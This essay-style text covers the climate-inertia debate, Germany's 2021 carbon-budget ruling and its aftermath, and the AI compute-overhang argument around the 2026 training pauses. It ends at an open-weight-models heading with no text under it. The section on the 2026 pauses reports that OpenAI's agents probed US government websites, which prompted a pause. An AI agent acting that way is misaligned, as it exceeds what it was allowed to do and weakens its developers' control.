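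The disagreement is partly about how long the lag lasts. Warming from a burst of carbon dioxide takes 40 years to peak in DICE, William Nordhaus's economic model of climate change, but five to ten years in the large climate models. Dietz and Venmans attribute the long delay in Lemoine and Rudik's work to its use of the DICE climate model.

The other part concerns how carbon dioxide leaves the air. Lemoine and Rudik's basic model removes the same share of the extra gas every year, so almost none of it remains in the long run. In an online appendix, Mattauch and colleagues object that the carbon cycle works on several timescales. Oceans and plants take up some of the gas quickly, but part of it stays in the air for thousands of years.

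Dietz and Venmans argue that the carbon price should follow the simple Hotelling rule and rise at the interest rate. Many economists had added the decay rate, because in a model with a single decay rate, gas emitted early has more time to disappear, which also gives people a reason to postpone cuts. But early emissions fill the natural sinks sooner, so later emissions leave the air more slowly, and the two effects roughly cancel.

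Lemoine and Rudik (2020) replied that their original article had already tested a more realistic carbon model, which gave a tax path very similar to the one their critics found. They maintained that the simplified temperature model did not change their qualitative conclusions, and that accounting for inertia lowers the starting tax by 42% and the cost of emissions cuts by 39%.

Climate science supports the critics on the length of the lag, because five to ten years gives carbon sinks little time to absorb the excess before warming occurs. The two sides are closer on policy than they appear from their abstracts, because their tax paths nearly match once the carbon cycle is modelled realistically. Even a starting tax 42% lower would apply to emissions from the first year.

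## Germany's 2021 climate ruling: a carbon budget used in court

Economists use a carbon budget to find the cheapest schedule of emissions cuts. In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used one to decide whether parliament had left so many of the cuts until after 2030 that it violated the rights of people who were still children.

### From a yearly target to a total

Early climate policy mostly set percentage targets. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, for instance, rich countries promised to cut their emissions in 2008–2012 to a few per cent below the 1990 level. A carbon budget limits total emissions, whereas a percentage target or a net-zero date leaves open how much people emit before then.

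Scientists had offered policymakers carbon budgets in various forms since the 1980s. The idea gained official standing with the IPCC's 2013 report, which estimated that all-time emissions had to stay within about 2,900 GtCO2 for a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 2 °C. People had emitted about 1,900 GtCO2 of that by 2011.

Researchers could compare the remaining budget of 1,000 GtCO2 with the coal, oil and gas that companies and governments already owned. In 2015, Christophe McGlade and Paul Ekins of University College London estimated that a third of oil reserves, half of gas reserves and over 80% of coal reserves would have to stay in the ground until 2050 for a good chance of meeting the 2 °C limit. Their estimate gave campaigners an argument against opening new mines and wells, and raised the question of whose fuel should stay unburned.

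The governments that negotiated the Paris Agreement later that year agreed to limit warming and to reach net zero in the second half of the century, but they did not include a carbon budget. A budget would probably have been harder to agree on, because countries would have had to divide it among themselves, while each country can set its own net-zero date.

Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 aimed to cut emissions to 55% below 1990 levels by 2030 and to reach net zero by 2050. It set yearly emission limits only up to 2030 and left the government to set the later ones by decree in 2025.

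### The complaints and the 6.7 billion tonnes

Forty-five people and two environmental associations challenged the Act in four constitutional complaints. The complainants included German children and teenagers, people living on German islands or near the coast, and 15 people from Bangladesh and Nepal. Eight judges of the Federal Constitutional Court decided the case unanimously in the *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021).

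Most of the complainants' arguments failed. The judges dismissed the two associations' complaints because German law does not let them sue as advocates of nature, and rejected the complaint from people in Bangladesh and Nepal. They also found that the state had not breached its duty to protect life, health and property from climate change. Judges enforce that duty only when protection is missing, plainly unsuitable or far too weak, and parliament had at least taken steps towards climate neutrality. The German complainants won on a narrower point about their future freedom, which the judges explained using a carbon budget.

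The figure came from the German Advisory Council on the Environment (SRU), seven professors who advise the government. It gave Germany 6.7 GtCO2 from the start of 2020, for a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.75 °C. Its main steps are easy to retrace approximately:

1. In 2018 the IPCC put the global budget from that year at 420 GtCO2 for 1.5 °C and 1,170 GtCO2 for 2 °C, both with a 67% chance. Halfway between them is about 800.
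2. The advisory council counted from 2016, when the Paris Agreement took effect. Two more years of world emissions, at about 40 GtCO2 each, bring the total to 880.
3. Germans made up 1.1% of the world's population in 2016, and 1.1% of 880 is 9.7.
4. Germany emitted about 0.76 GtCO2 a year from 2016 to 2019, or 3.0 in all, which leaves between 6.6 and 6.7.

The yearly amounts in the Act added up to about 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2030. About 88% of German emissions are carbon dioxide, so the Act permitted a little over 6 billion tonnes of CO2. Less than 1 billion tonnes of the national budget would remain after 2030, before counting forests, land use, and international flights and shipping. Emissions in 2030 would still be about 0.5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, so the judges concluded that the remainder would barely last another year.

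### Why lenient targets threaten freedom

Article 20a of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for the sake of future generations. The judges read this as a duty to reach climate neutrality. Courts have to weigh that duty against other interests, but the judges held that its weight grows as the climate warms.

That growing weight explains why the judges let people sue over restrictions that nobody had yet imposed. When the budget is nearly gone, a government may be able to ban activities that it could not reasonably ban today, and the courts may have to uphold the ban. Someone who waits until then to sue could therefore lose. The later law would impose the restrictions, but the 2019 Act already helped determine how harsh they would have to be. The judges called this an "advance interference-like effect" on freedom.

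Almost every freedom is at stake because nearly everything people do causes some emissions, from heating a home to buying clothes. How much freedom people lose depends on how many tonnes remain and how much time they have to adapt. A ban on petrol cars restricts people little if their country already has clean trains and cars and makes them without emissions. Without those alternatives, which take many years to build, the same ban leaves many people without transport.

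The complainants feared an "emergency stop", with some reason, because each further year of waiting raises the required rate of cuts by more than the last. The judges applied this pattern to fairness between generations, ruling that one generation may not use up a large part of the budget while bearing a small share of the effort if that leaves the next with drastic cuts and serious losses of freedom.

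The Federal Constitutional Court left the 55% target in force and only required parliament to regulate the path after 2030 in more detail by the end of 2022. According to the court's press summary, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the old arrangement required the government to draw up only one further plan, in 2025, and did not ensure that this plan would reach far enough ahead. Companies and households needed to know early how little they would be able to emit, so that they could change what they built and bought.

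The judges wrote that the oceans and plants absorb only small amounts of human emissions, but the actual share is about half. This error does not undermine the argument, because the warming from carbon dioxide persists even as some of the gas leaves the air.

### Deciding with an uncertain budget

Both sides disputed the budget figures. The federal government thought them too uncertain to support any conclusion. In Clean Energy Wire's *Court ruling forces govt to rethink climate policy*, a law professor on the complainants' side recalled arguing that the IPCC's budget was still too large.

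The judges listed the uncertainties that the IPCC had itself reported for the global budget:

| Source of uncertainty | Possible change in the global budget |
|---|---|
| How strongly the climate responds to emissions | 400 GtCO2 either way |
| How much the planet had already warmed | 250 GtCO2 either way |
| Future emissions of other greenhouse gases | 250 GtCO2 either way |
| Thawing permafrost and methane from wetlands | up to 100 GtCO2 less |

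These uncertainties are large next to a budget of 420 or even 1,170 GtCO2, so the judges declined to treat 6.7 GtCO2 as an exact legal limit. The emissions allowed under the Act would have used up most of that amount by 2030 without exceeding it, and the judges could not say that parliament had broken its duty to protect the climate.

But the court also pointed out that the true budget could as easily be smaller than the estimate as larger. It held that where harm may be serious or irreversible, parliament must take account of sufficiently reliable signs of it, even without certainty. Germany could still make an orderly transition under the Act if the national budget turned out to be several billion tonnes larger, provided it started early, but a smaller budget would mean severe restrictions with little warning. A plan for the years after 2030 made sense in either case, so the lack of one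 was unlawful even though the 2030 target was not.

Because of the uncertainty, the court upheld the target, but it did not excuse the gap in the plan. In *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, the jurist Andreas Buser of the Free University of Berlin regrets that the target was upheld. He praises the findings on fairness between generations but considers the operative part of the decision rather limited, which he blames on the doubts about the national budget.

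### What parliament did next

The government reacted within months, and an amended Act took effect in August 2021. It raised the target for 2030 from 55% to 65% below 1990 levels, added a target of 88% for 2040 and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045 (Greipl and Hugo, *Was ist vom "historischen" Klima-Beschluss geblieben?*, a review for the broadcaster ZDF five years after the ruling).

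Parliament loosened the Act again in 2024. Transport, buildings and other sectors no longer have binding targets of their own, and only total emissions count. This change has some physical basis, because a tonne of CO2 from a car warms the planet as much as a tonne from a power station. However, critics object that Germany can reach neutrality only if every sector changes. Falling emissions from electricity now make up for stagnation in transport and weak progress in buildings, but cars and boilers bought today will still be running in the 2030s.

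The new targets also do less to keep Germany within its carbon budget than they appear to. *Where do we stand with Germany’s CO₂ Budget?* (SRU, 2024), the advisory council's update, found that the country had already used up its share of the global budget for 1.5 °C. For 1.75 °C, it had 3.8 GtCO2 left from the start of 2024, enough to last until 2036 if emissions fell linearly to zero.

Germany would exceed its carbon budget even if it met every target in the amended Act. Suppose its greenhouse gas emissions fall in a straight line between targets, starting from about 650 million tonnes in 2024, and carbon dioxide still makes up 88% of the total. The country would then emit about 3.4 GtCO2 from 2024 to 2030 and another 2.7 by 2045, or 6.1 in all. The budget is 3.8 GtCO2 and would run out in 2032. The judges had objected to an Act that left less than 1 GtCO2 for the time after 2030, and the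 amended one leaves about 0.4, partly because estimates of the global budget have fallen since the first calculation.

At the end of 2026, Germany has a little over 2 GtCO2 left of its share of the 1.75 °C carbon budget, or about four years of emissions at the present rate.

It is also unlikely to meet all its targets. The amended Act sets a total for 2021–2030, and forecasts of whether the country will stay within it have become worse:

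- In 2024, government projections left 47 million tonnes to spare, according to the Council of Experts on Climate Change's *Summary Special Report Review Projection Data 2024* (2024). This council checks Germany's progress under the Act.
- In 2025, the council thought that the projections underestimated emissions by about as much as the country still had to spare, as Technopolis Group's *The Council of Experts on Climate Change presents 2025 review report* explains.
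- In 2026, the council expected Germany to exceed the total by 60 to 100 million tonnes, as reported by Velyka, in *Germany risks failing to meet its 2040 climate targets*.

An excess of that size is only one or two months of German emissions. The shortfall after 2030 is much larger. In its 2025 review, the Council of Experts on Climate Change noted that the projections still showed emissions of 204 million tonnes, about a sixth of the 1990 level, in 2045, when the country is meant to be climate-neutral. The projections also showed German forests and land as a source of emissions until 2045 and beyond, mainly because the forests are in poor condition. The government had hoped that forests and land would absorb some of the remaining emissions.

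### How large is a fair share?

Scientists can estimate the global budget, but they cannot derive Germany's share from physics. *Stellungnahme des Sachverständigenrats für Umweltfragen zu den Verfassungsbeschwerden* (2025), a statement to the court on later complaints by the advisory council (SRU), calls the choice of a sharing rule the most important value judgement in the calculation. Its figures for 1.75 °C show how much the choice matters.

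| Sharing rule | What Germany has left for 1.75 °C |
|---|---|
| By population, counting from 2016 | 3.8 GtCO2 from 2024, enough until 2036 on a straight line |
| By population, counting from 1992 | Nothing since about 2020 |
| A quarter more than its population share, because the economy depends on fossil fuels | 4.8 GtCO2 from 2025, enough until 2040 on a straight line |

Governments adopted the United Nations climate convention in 1992, which makes that year a natural starting point for holding countries responsible for past emissions. Germany has produced 4.6% of all historical greenhouse gas emissions but has about 1.1% of the world's people. The advisory council therefore regards its own figure as an upper limit that is generous to Germany. A rule that lets every country cut its emissions in a straight line to zero by the same date would be even more generous to rich countries, because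 it starts from what they emit now. Critics of GWP* call this kind of starting point grandfathering.

If each country picks the rule that suits it best, the national shares add up to far more than the global budget. The advisory council says a country should choose a rule it would accept for everyone else. Countries could still disagree, since a poor country could reasonably want a rule that counts past emissions, but this test excludes the most convenient choices. A government that names no figure for its share avoids the argument altogether.

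The judges found no specific rule in the constitution for sharing emissions cuts among countries, but held that parliament may not choose Germany's contribution arbitrarily or avoid a duty to cut emissions by saying that nobody can determine its share. They also rejected the argument that Germany causes only 2% of world emissions and cannot stop climate change alone. Every country can say the same about itself or some part of its emissions, and the Paris Agreement depends on countries trusting one another to act.

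A national budget has another weakness in the European Union, which sets a joint cap on its members' emissions from power stations and heavy industry. When a German power station closes, companies elsewhere may buy its unused permits, and total emissions stay the same unless governments withdraw those permits.

### Should judges decide this?

The more political objection is that elected politicians should decide how fast a country changes its economy. The judges replied that the constitution protects the environment partly because politicians think in election cycles and future generations have no vote. Parliament had also named the Paris limits as the basis of the Act, and the judges held it to that choice until it openly made another.

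The charge that the judges overreached is not very convincing, because the court ordered so little. Parliament could have kept its 2030 target and complied by improving its planning procedure, but it chose to tighten the targets.

The judges' prediction about the future is easier to doubt. Future Germans will face abrupt emissions cuts only if their government insists on staying within the budget. If it misses the limit instead, they will have more freedom to emit but a hotter climate. The world is already missing the 1.5 °C limit, and the figures above suggest that Germany is about to exceed its share of the budget for 1.75 °C. In 2021 the judges wrote that the state could justify exceeding the limit only under strict conditions, but they have yet to show how they would enforce that.

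### Britain and Switzerland

Britain put limits on total emissions into law without a court ruling. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the government sets a limit on greenhouse gas emissions for each five-year period, about twelve years ahead. Ministers can cover an excess by borrowing from the next period, but no more than 1% of its budget. The sixth budget, for 2033–2037, is 965 million tonnes. In February 2025 the government's advisers, the Climate Change Committee, recommended 535 million tonnes for the seventh, which covers 2038–2042 and would bring emissions 87% below 1990 levels. The Act gave the government until the end of June 2026 to set the seventh budget in law. Ministers could borrow about 5 million tonnes from a budget of that size, roughly ten days of emissions at the sixth budget's average rate.

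This solves much of the problem that the German judges identified, because people can see well in advance what they will have to manage with, and a government can shift little of its burden onto the next. British courts also enforce the Act. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting the budgets were unlawful. But the advisers base the budgets mainly on what they think the country can achieve on the way to net zero in 2050, rather than starting from a share of a global total. So Britain could have strict budgets while Anderson and his colleagues calculated that it planned to emit at least twice its fair share. Parliament can also repeal the Act by an ordinary vote, and in 2025 the Conservative opposition promised to do so.

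Switzerland had no carbon budget and no ruling like Germany's when an association of older women took it to the European Court of Human Rights. In April 2024 the court found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because it had not quantified its emission limits, through a carbon budget or otherwise. The Swiss government had argued that no accepted method existed for calculating a national budget. The judges rejected this argument, citing the German ruling. They differed from the German court on who may sue, accepting the association's complaint and rejecting those of the individual women. The Swiss parliament protested against the judgment, and the Council of Europe's member governments, which supervise compliance, still had the case open in 2025.

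Later rulings have strengthened the duty to act without dividing up the global budget. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that 1.5 °C is the main temperature goal states have agreed on, and that their climate plans must together be capable of achieving it. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in Norway's licensing of Arctic oil exploration, but it required governments to assess the emissions from burning the oil before approving its extraction. The German court had already limited the reach of its 2021 ruling in January 2022, when it refused to hear complaints that several federal states lacked adequate climate laws, because those states had not been assigned emissions budgets of their own.

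The Federal Constitutional Court now has to decide how far its 2021 ruling reaches. Four complaints from 2024 are before it, and some of the complainants filed a detailed reply to the government in March 2026, according to *Fünfter Jahrestag des Klima-Urteils*, a press release from one complainant, the Solarenergie-Förderverein Deutschland. The complainants argue that Germany must become climate-neutral well before 2045. Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik* (2026) reports that the environmental association BUND and others announced a further complaint, against three laws, on 30 November 2026. Deutschlandfunk's *Nicht mit dem Klimaschutz vereinbar* (2026) lists these as a law that still allows new gas and oil heating, subsidies for new gas power stations, and permission for companies to store carbon dioxide underground. BUND argues that the laws will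 tie the country to oil and gas far beyond 2045.

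## AI pauses and computing power: the overhang argument

A government that delays cutting carbon dioxide emissions uses up its carbon budget and must cut faster later. With AI, some researchers expect holding back to cause problems instead. If developers stopped training larger models for two years, factories would still make chips and researchers would still look for better methods. When the pause ended, developers could use all the new chips and methods, and AI could suddenly become much more capable.

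An overhang is available computing power or know-how that nobody yet uses to build more capable AI. If an overhang builds up during a pause, AI capabilities could jump suddenly when the pause ends. Sudden jumps worry safety researchers, who learn a great deal by testing existing systems and would have little time to study one level of capability before the next arrived. If the overhang argument is right, a pause could be more dangerous than steady progress.

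Developers train a large model by running thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The size of a training run is the number of calculations it takes. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, so many proposals for a pause would limit the size of runs.

### An idea older than the pause debate

Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman presented an early version of the argument at a conference in October 2010. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarizes their claim that runaway growth set off by machine intelligence would probably be slower and more predictable if it happened early. Chips keep improving while researchers search for the right software, so the later the software arrives, the more computing power will be available to run it. Another blog post, *future technology merger or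 trainwreck* (2011), quotes a similar argument that uses the phrase "hardware overhang". On this view, the first AI might start out on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than human-level intelligence needs.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that by the time somebody writes software with human-level intelligence, there may be enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. He called this a "hardware overhang". AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines the term in much the same way in its 2018 reference page *Hardware overhang*.

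In these early accounts, chips pile up because researchers don't yet know how to write the software, not because anyone has paused development. The present meaning appears in Zach Stein-Perlman's 2023 post for AI Impacts, *Cruxes for overhang*. He writes that an overhang exists to the extent that leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable, especially with larger training runs, if they wanted to and the rules let them.

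The older meaning still matters, because training a model takes far more chips than running it. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about 8. On those figures, the chips that trained the model could run about 1,250 copies of it once training ended. A limit on training runs does not close that gap, and if the total number of chips keeps growing, so does the number of copies people could run.

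*taboo compute overhang*, a discussion on LessWrong, distinguishes another meaning of the term. Once developers have built an AI as capable as a human and AI is doing the research, they might soon find a design for a much more intelligent AI that takes no more computing power to train.

### What piles up, and under which pause

A developer can train a more capable model with better chips, more chips, more money or better algorithms. (An algorithm here means a method of training or running a model.) Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, has estimated how fast several of these change:

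- The largest training runs have grown 4 to 5 times a year.
- The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years, which is about 1.3 times a year.
- The world's installed stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. This counts both better chips and more of them.
- Thanks to better algorithms, the computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months.

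A dollar buys only 1.3 times as much computing each year as it did the year before, so most of the growth in the size of training runs has come from spending more money to run more chips for longer.

Better algorithms can matter as much as better chips, in AI and in other fields. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* mentions a production-planning problem, from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

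Which of these continue depends on what people stop.

| What stops | Better chips | More chips | Money | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the largest training runs | Continue | Continue, because people still use existing models | Continues, perhaps more slowly | Continue, mostly through smaller experiments |
| All research on more capable AI | Continue, perhaps more slowly | Continue, but with less demand | Probably falls | Mostly stop |
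| That research and the making of AI chips | Mostly stop | Stop, and old chips wear out | Falls | Mostly stop |

A pause on only the largest training runs is probably the easiest to agree on, but it leaves the largest overhang. A ban on better chips would be much harder to pass, because people also use these chips for video games, scientific computing and existing AI models.

Pausing one input can also make the others more dangerous. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* divides the overhang into money, efficient hardware and efficient software, and models the top speed at which AI could improve once AI systems do the research themselves. If such systems are only a few years away, pausing work on software efficiency could greatly increase that top speed in the model. More investment could also do this, partly because developers would have the chips to run more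 of these systems from the start.

### A two-year pause in numbers

Suppose every developer stops increasing the size of its training runs for two years. Without the pause, the largest run would have grown fivefold each year, reaching 5 × 5 = 25 times its present size.

If developers spend the same money on a run after the pause as before it, only better chips help them. Computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, so in two years it grows by

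2^(2 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 1.7

Suppose chip makers kept selling during the pause and the total computing power of the world's chips grew 3.3-fold each year. After two years it would be 3.3 × 3.3 ≈ 11 times as large. A developer using the same share of it as before could then start a training run about 11 times the size of today's largest.

The path without a pause still reaches 25 because training runs have been growing faster than the chip stock. To keep up that growth for two years, developers would need about 2.3 times (25 ÷ 11) today's share of the world's chips. A developer that took that larger share immediately after the pause could also reach 25.

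The last column of the table assumes that algorithms keep improving at their usual rate during the pause, so that after two years each calculation accomplishes 8 times as much.

| On the first day after the pause | Largest possible run (today = 1) | Time behind the path without a pause | Run's worth with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same money, better chips | 1.7 | 20 months | 14 |
| Same share of a larger chip stock | 11 | 6 months | 87 |
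| Larger share, as if there had been no pause | 25 | None | 200 |
| For comparison: no pause | 25 | – | 200 |

The third column assumes that runs grow fivefold each year again after the pause. If developers keep the same share of the chip stock, the two-year pause delays every later model size by only about six months. If the pause also slowed chip sales, so that the stock doubled each year, the largest possible run would be 4 times today's and the delay would be about 14 months.

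On these assumptions, the paused path can catch up with the other but never passes it. People can store chips during a pause, but a chip that stands idle for two years does not save up two years of calculations for later. To train a larger model than they would have without a pause, developers would have to use more of the world's chips or run them for longer. A government in a hurry might make them do that, but the pause itself would not supply any extra chips.

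The path without a pause might even run higher than the table shows. Stein-Perlman lists several ways AI progress leads to more progress: better models bring in revenue, attract investors and skilled staff, and speed up research. A pause would interrupt all of these, so full catch-up is less likely than a simple extrapolation suggests.

Some estimates of the jump are much larger. One opponent of a pause calculated that after three years, developers could make their training runs effectively 32,000 times larger. That figure is the product of a 64-fold gain from better chips, a 64-fold gain from better algorithms and an 8-fold gain from more money. But at Epoch AI's rates, three years without a pause would make training runs only about 2,800 times larger. The higher estimate depends on chips improving 64-fold in three years, whereas computing power per dollar has been growing about 2.3-fold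 in that time.

An 11-fold increase would still be abrupt. Without a pause, training runs take about 18 months to grow that much. After a pause, a developer could attempt the whole increase in a single run, which would take months and might go badly. Stein-Perlman thinks a very large run goes better if the developer has done one a tenth of the size a year earlier, though he doesn't know how much better.

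### Is a late jump worse than steady growth?

Opponents of a pause rely heavily on the argument that safety research needs feedback. Engineers seldom get a complex system right the first time, so they test it and correct the faults they find. During a pause, safety researchers could test their ideas only on models of the present size. When it ended, the next models might be so much more capable that researchers could learn little about them from the old tests. Opponents also expect governments to lift a pause in a disorderly rush.

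In the 11-fold case, safety researchers get two more years with today's models but lose most of the 18 months they would have spent with models of intermediate size. Whether this helps them depends on which period is more useful. Stein-Perlman thinks time is more valuable near the end, when researchers have stronger models to study and can see the danger more clearly. This view favours opponents of a pause if that stage is near.

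How the pause ends also matters. Stein-Perlman prefers a gradually rising ceiling, or safety audits of large runs, to a ban that expires. A ceiling that rose fivefold each year from the end of the pause would eliminate the jump. But because the chips would already exist, the ceiling would continue for almost six more years to limit developers who used their old share of the stock.

Defenders of a pause reply that if a dangerous system would otherwise arrive within the two years, the pause gains time, whatever happens afterwards. They also expect a pause to lower demand for everything that goes into AI, including chips, data centres and young researchers, and developers could not quickly rebuild the supply. They add that an overhang leaves safety researchers with less time only if developers can use it up faster than they would otherwise have covered the last stretch towards superintelligence.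 If that stretch would have lasted a year or two, and using up the overhang also takes a year, safety researchers lose little time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, reject the overhang argument more bluntly. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call racing ahead for this reason "suicidal". They doubt that steady growth in computing power would keep progress gradual, because an AI that at first needed much of the world's computing power might soon design better algorithms and chips, and thousands of fast copies could follow. They also think researchers are nowhere near knowing how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and that building more AIs sooner does not solve that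 problem.

If Anyone Builds It also points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. This doesn't refute the argument, but it was inconsistent with it, because anyone who wants a small overhang has a reason to build chips slowly.

The threshold argument depends on the claim that AI improves abruptly past some point. If it does, researchers get little time with the dangerous systems whether growth is steady or a pause is followed by a jump, so the extra years before those systems arrive are worth having. If AI improves gradually instead, the intermediate models are more useful to researchers, and the overhang is a more serious drawback of a pause.

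### Looking for a precedent

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for past cases in which an outside event stopped a technology's progress while its main input kept improving, and the technology then progressed unusually fast. He drew on 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, several hundred graphs in all, and found no good example.

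The closest example was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted attempts in 1939, and apart from one new record in 1947, little happened until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed the jet engine for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds rose very fast for two years but didn't quite reach the pre-war trend, and another standstill followed.

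The bandwidth of optical cables stayed flat for a time and then climbed steeply back to its old trend, as the overhang argument predicts. But the flat stretch came from the technology itself, because the next generation of cable needed three changes at once. Heninger also considered the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industry improved greatly during those years, yet Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. He could not find production cost figures to settle the matter.

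He offers several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences halted all experiments that combined DNA from different sources. After a 1975 conference, strict guidelines replaced the ban, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the ban. A ban also drives away investors and, more slowly, talented people. Finally, an input may stop improving if its main customer disappears. AI is a major market for the chips used to train it, whereas racing cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines.

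Heninger concludes that, if governments lifted the ban at all, AI progress would be more likely to resume at its old pace or a slower one than to jump. His search is useful evidence against treating a jump as the normal result, but it covers few real tests, because outside events rarely stop a technology for years and then stop restricting it completely. We can't conclude much from the lack of jumps in so few cases.

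A reader commenting at AI Impacts objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may depend mainly on computing power, which gets cheaper with or without a pause. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of pause. If governments stopped only the largest training runs, people would keep paying to use existing models, and chip makers would keep many of their customers. AI would then be more like the jet car than Heninger allows.

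### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held up training in 2026. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Hours later it announced that it had paused training its latest models, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months. In August it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

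The September pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI used it to tighten security and cut off internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, from an announcement covered in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

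Anthropic's postponement of pretraining was still in effect at the end of November, and Amodei says he will extend it if he is not satisfied with the company's safety work by January. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. The pause therefore slows the growth of know-how as well as the use of chips.

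At the growth rates above, pauses of this length can hardly create an overhang.

| Pause | Length | Growth of the largest runs in that time | Growth of the chip stock in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 2 weeks | 6% | 5% |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 5% | 4% |
| Anthropic, from November | 6 weeks or more | 20% | 15% |

After six weeks, Anthropic could start a run about a fifth larger than it would have started in November. That difference is far too small to show up in a model's abilities, particularly when other things are changing much faster. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought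 much of the speedup came from AI's help.

The models released since October can't settle the question either. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, but its pause began that month and applied to the pretraining of a later model, so it can have had little effect on them. Anthropic's next model will come out only after the postponed run has finished. By the end of November, OpenAI had been training again for just two months after an 11-day interruption.

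Outsiders cannot even check the dates. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The article still concludes that something in the schedule moved, because Anthropic told investors about a postponement of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. To study an overhang, researchers would need at least the dates and sizes of the runs before and after a pause.

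Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks matters that much only if a company that pauses cannot quickly catch up. If the overhang were easy to use, then soon after January Anthropic would be back where it would have been without the pause, and it would have lost little of its lead. Stein-Perlman argues more generally that a company's ability to catch up quickly determines both whether a pause leads to a jump and whether the company loses its lead. Critics who say that a pause will ruin the company that makes it and also cause a dangerous leap in its models need to explain how both can happen.

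Other critics want a much longer slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a piece for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to reach that agreement. The treatment of chips matters far more in a pause of that length. Over five years, better chips alone would quadruple the computing power a given budget buys. If the chip stock could keep growing 3.3-fold a year, which is doubtful, it would be nearly 400 times as large after five years.

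### A stock that grows while people hold back

Emitting carbon dioxide adds to the stock in the atmosphere, and halting emissions stops that stock from growing. A computing overhang grows during a pause in AI development, because people keep making chips and finding better algorithms. A simple rule that waiting is dangerous because stocks build up would therefore count against a pause. Sulphur dioxide is a closer comparison, because its haze hides warming much as a pause hides the growth of computing power. When the haze clears or the pause ends, roughly the same warming or AI progress happens as would have happened anyway, but much faster.

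The overhang does no harm while nobody uses it. The danger depends on how fast and in what way developers use it up, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet whatever people do next. So a large overhang can be fairly safe if a rule restricting its use stays in force, and a small one can be dangerous if developers use it all at once.

Chips add up, but less neatly than tonnes of emissions. Ten thousand chips in Texas and ten thousand in Japan make twenty thousand, but a developer can't easily train one model across both sites because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Algorithms hardly add up at all, because two companies may find the same one. Gains from chips and gains from algorithms multiply, which is why the table above reaches 87 from 11 and 8.

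Chips also age. Large cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over about five or six years in their accounts, and a five-year-old chip gives about a quarter as much computing power per dollar as a new one. Aging makes little difference while the stock is growing fast. If the stock grew 3.3 times a year, chips from before a two-year pause would make up only about 9% of it at the end, even if every one still worked. But if chip factories stopped too, most of the stock would be worn out or uneconomic within about six years, and the overhang would shrink. Algorithms don't wear out, although a company can lose know-how when its staff leave.

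Governments can also reduce the stock by limiting chip sales or requiring owners to register large clusters. Chips are easier to control than ideas because they are expensive and few companies make the most advanced ones. A country that limits only its own purchases leaves chip makers free to sell to everyone else. If just one developer pauses, its rivals will keep using a growing stock of chips.

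## Open-weight AI models: capability that cannot be recalled

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, are public, so anyone can copy and run it. A government can limit who buys chips, and a company can leave its own chips unused, but neither can do much about a model once its developer has published it. Published models are AI's strongest candidate for a stock that accumulates like carbon dioxide, because later restraint does not remove earlier releases.

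### Why nobody can withdraw published weights

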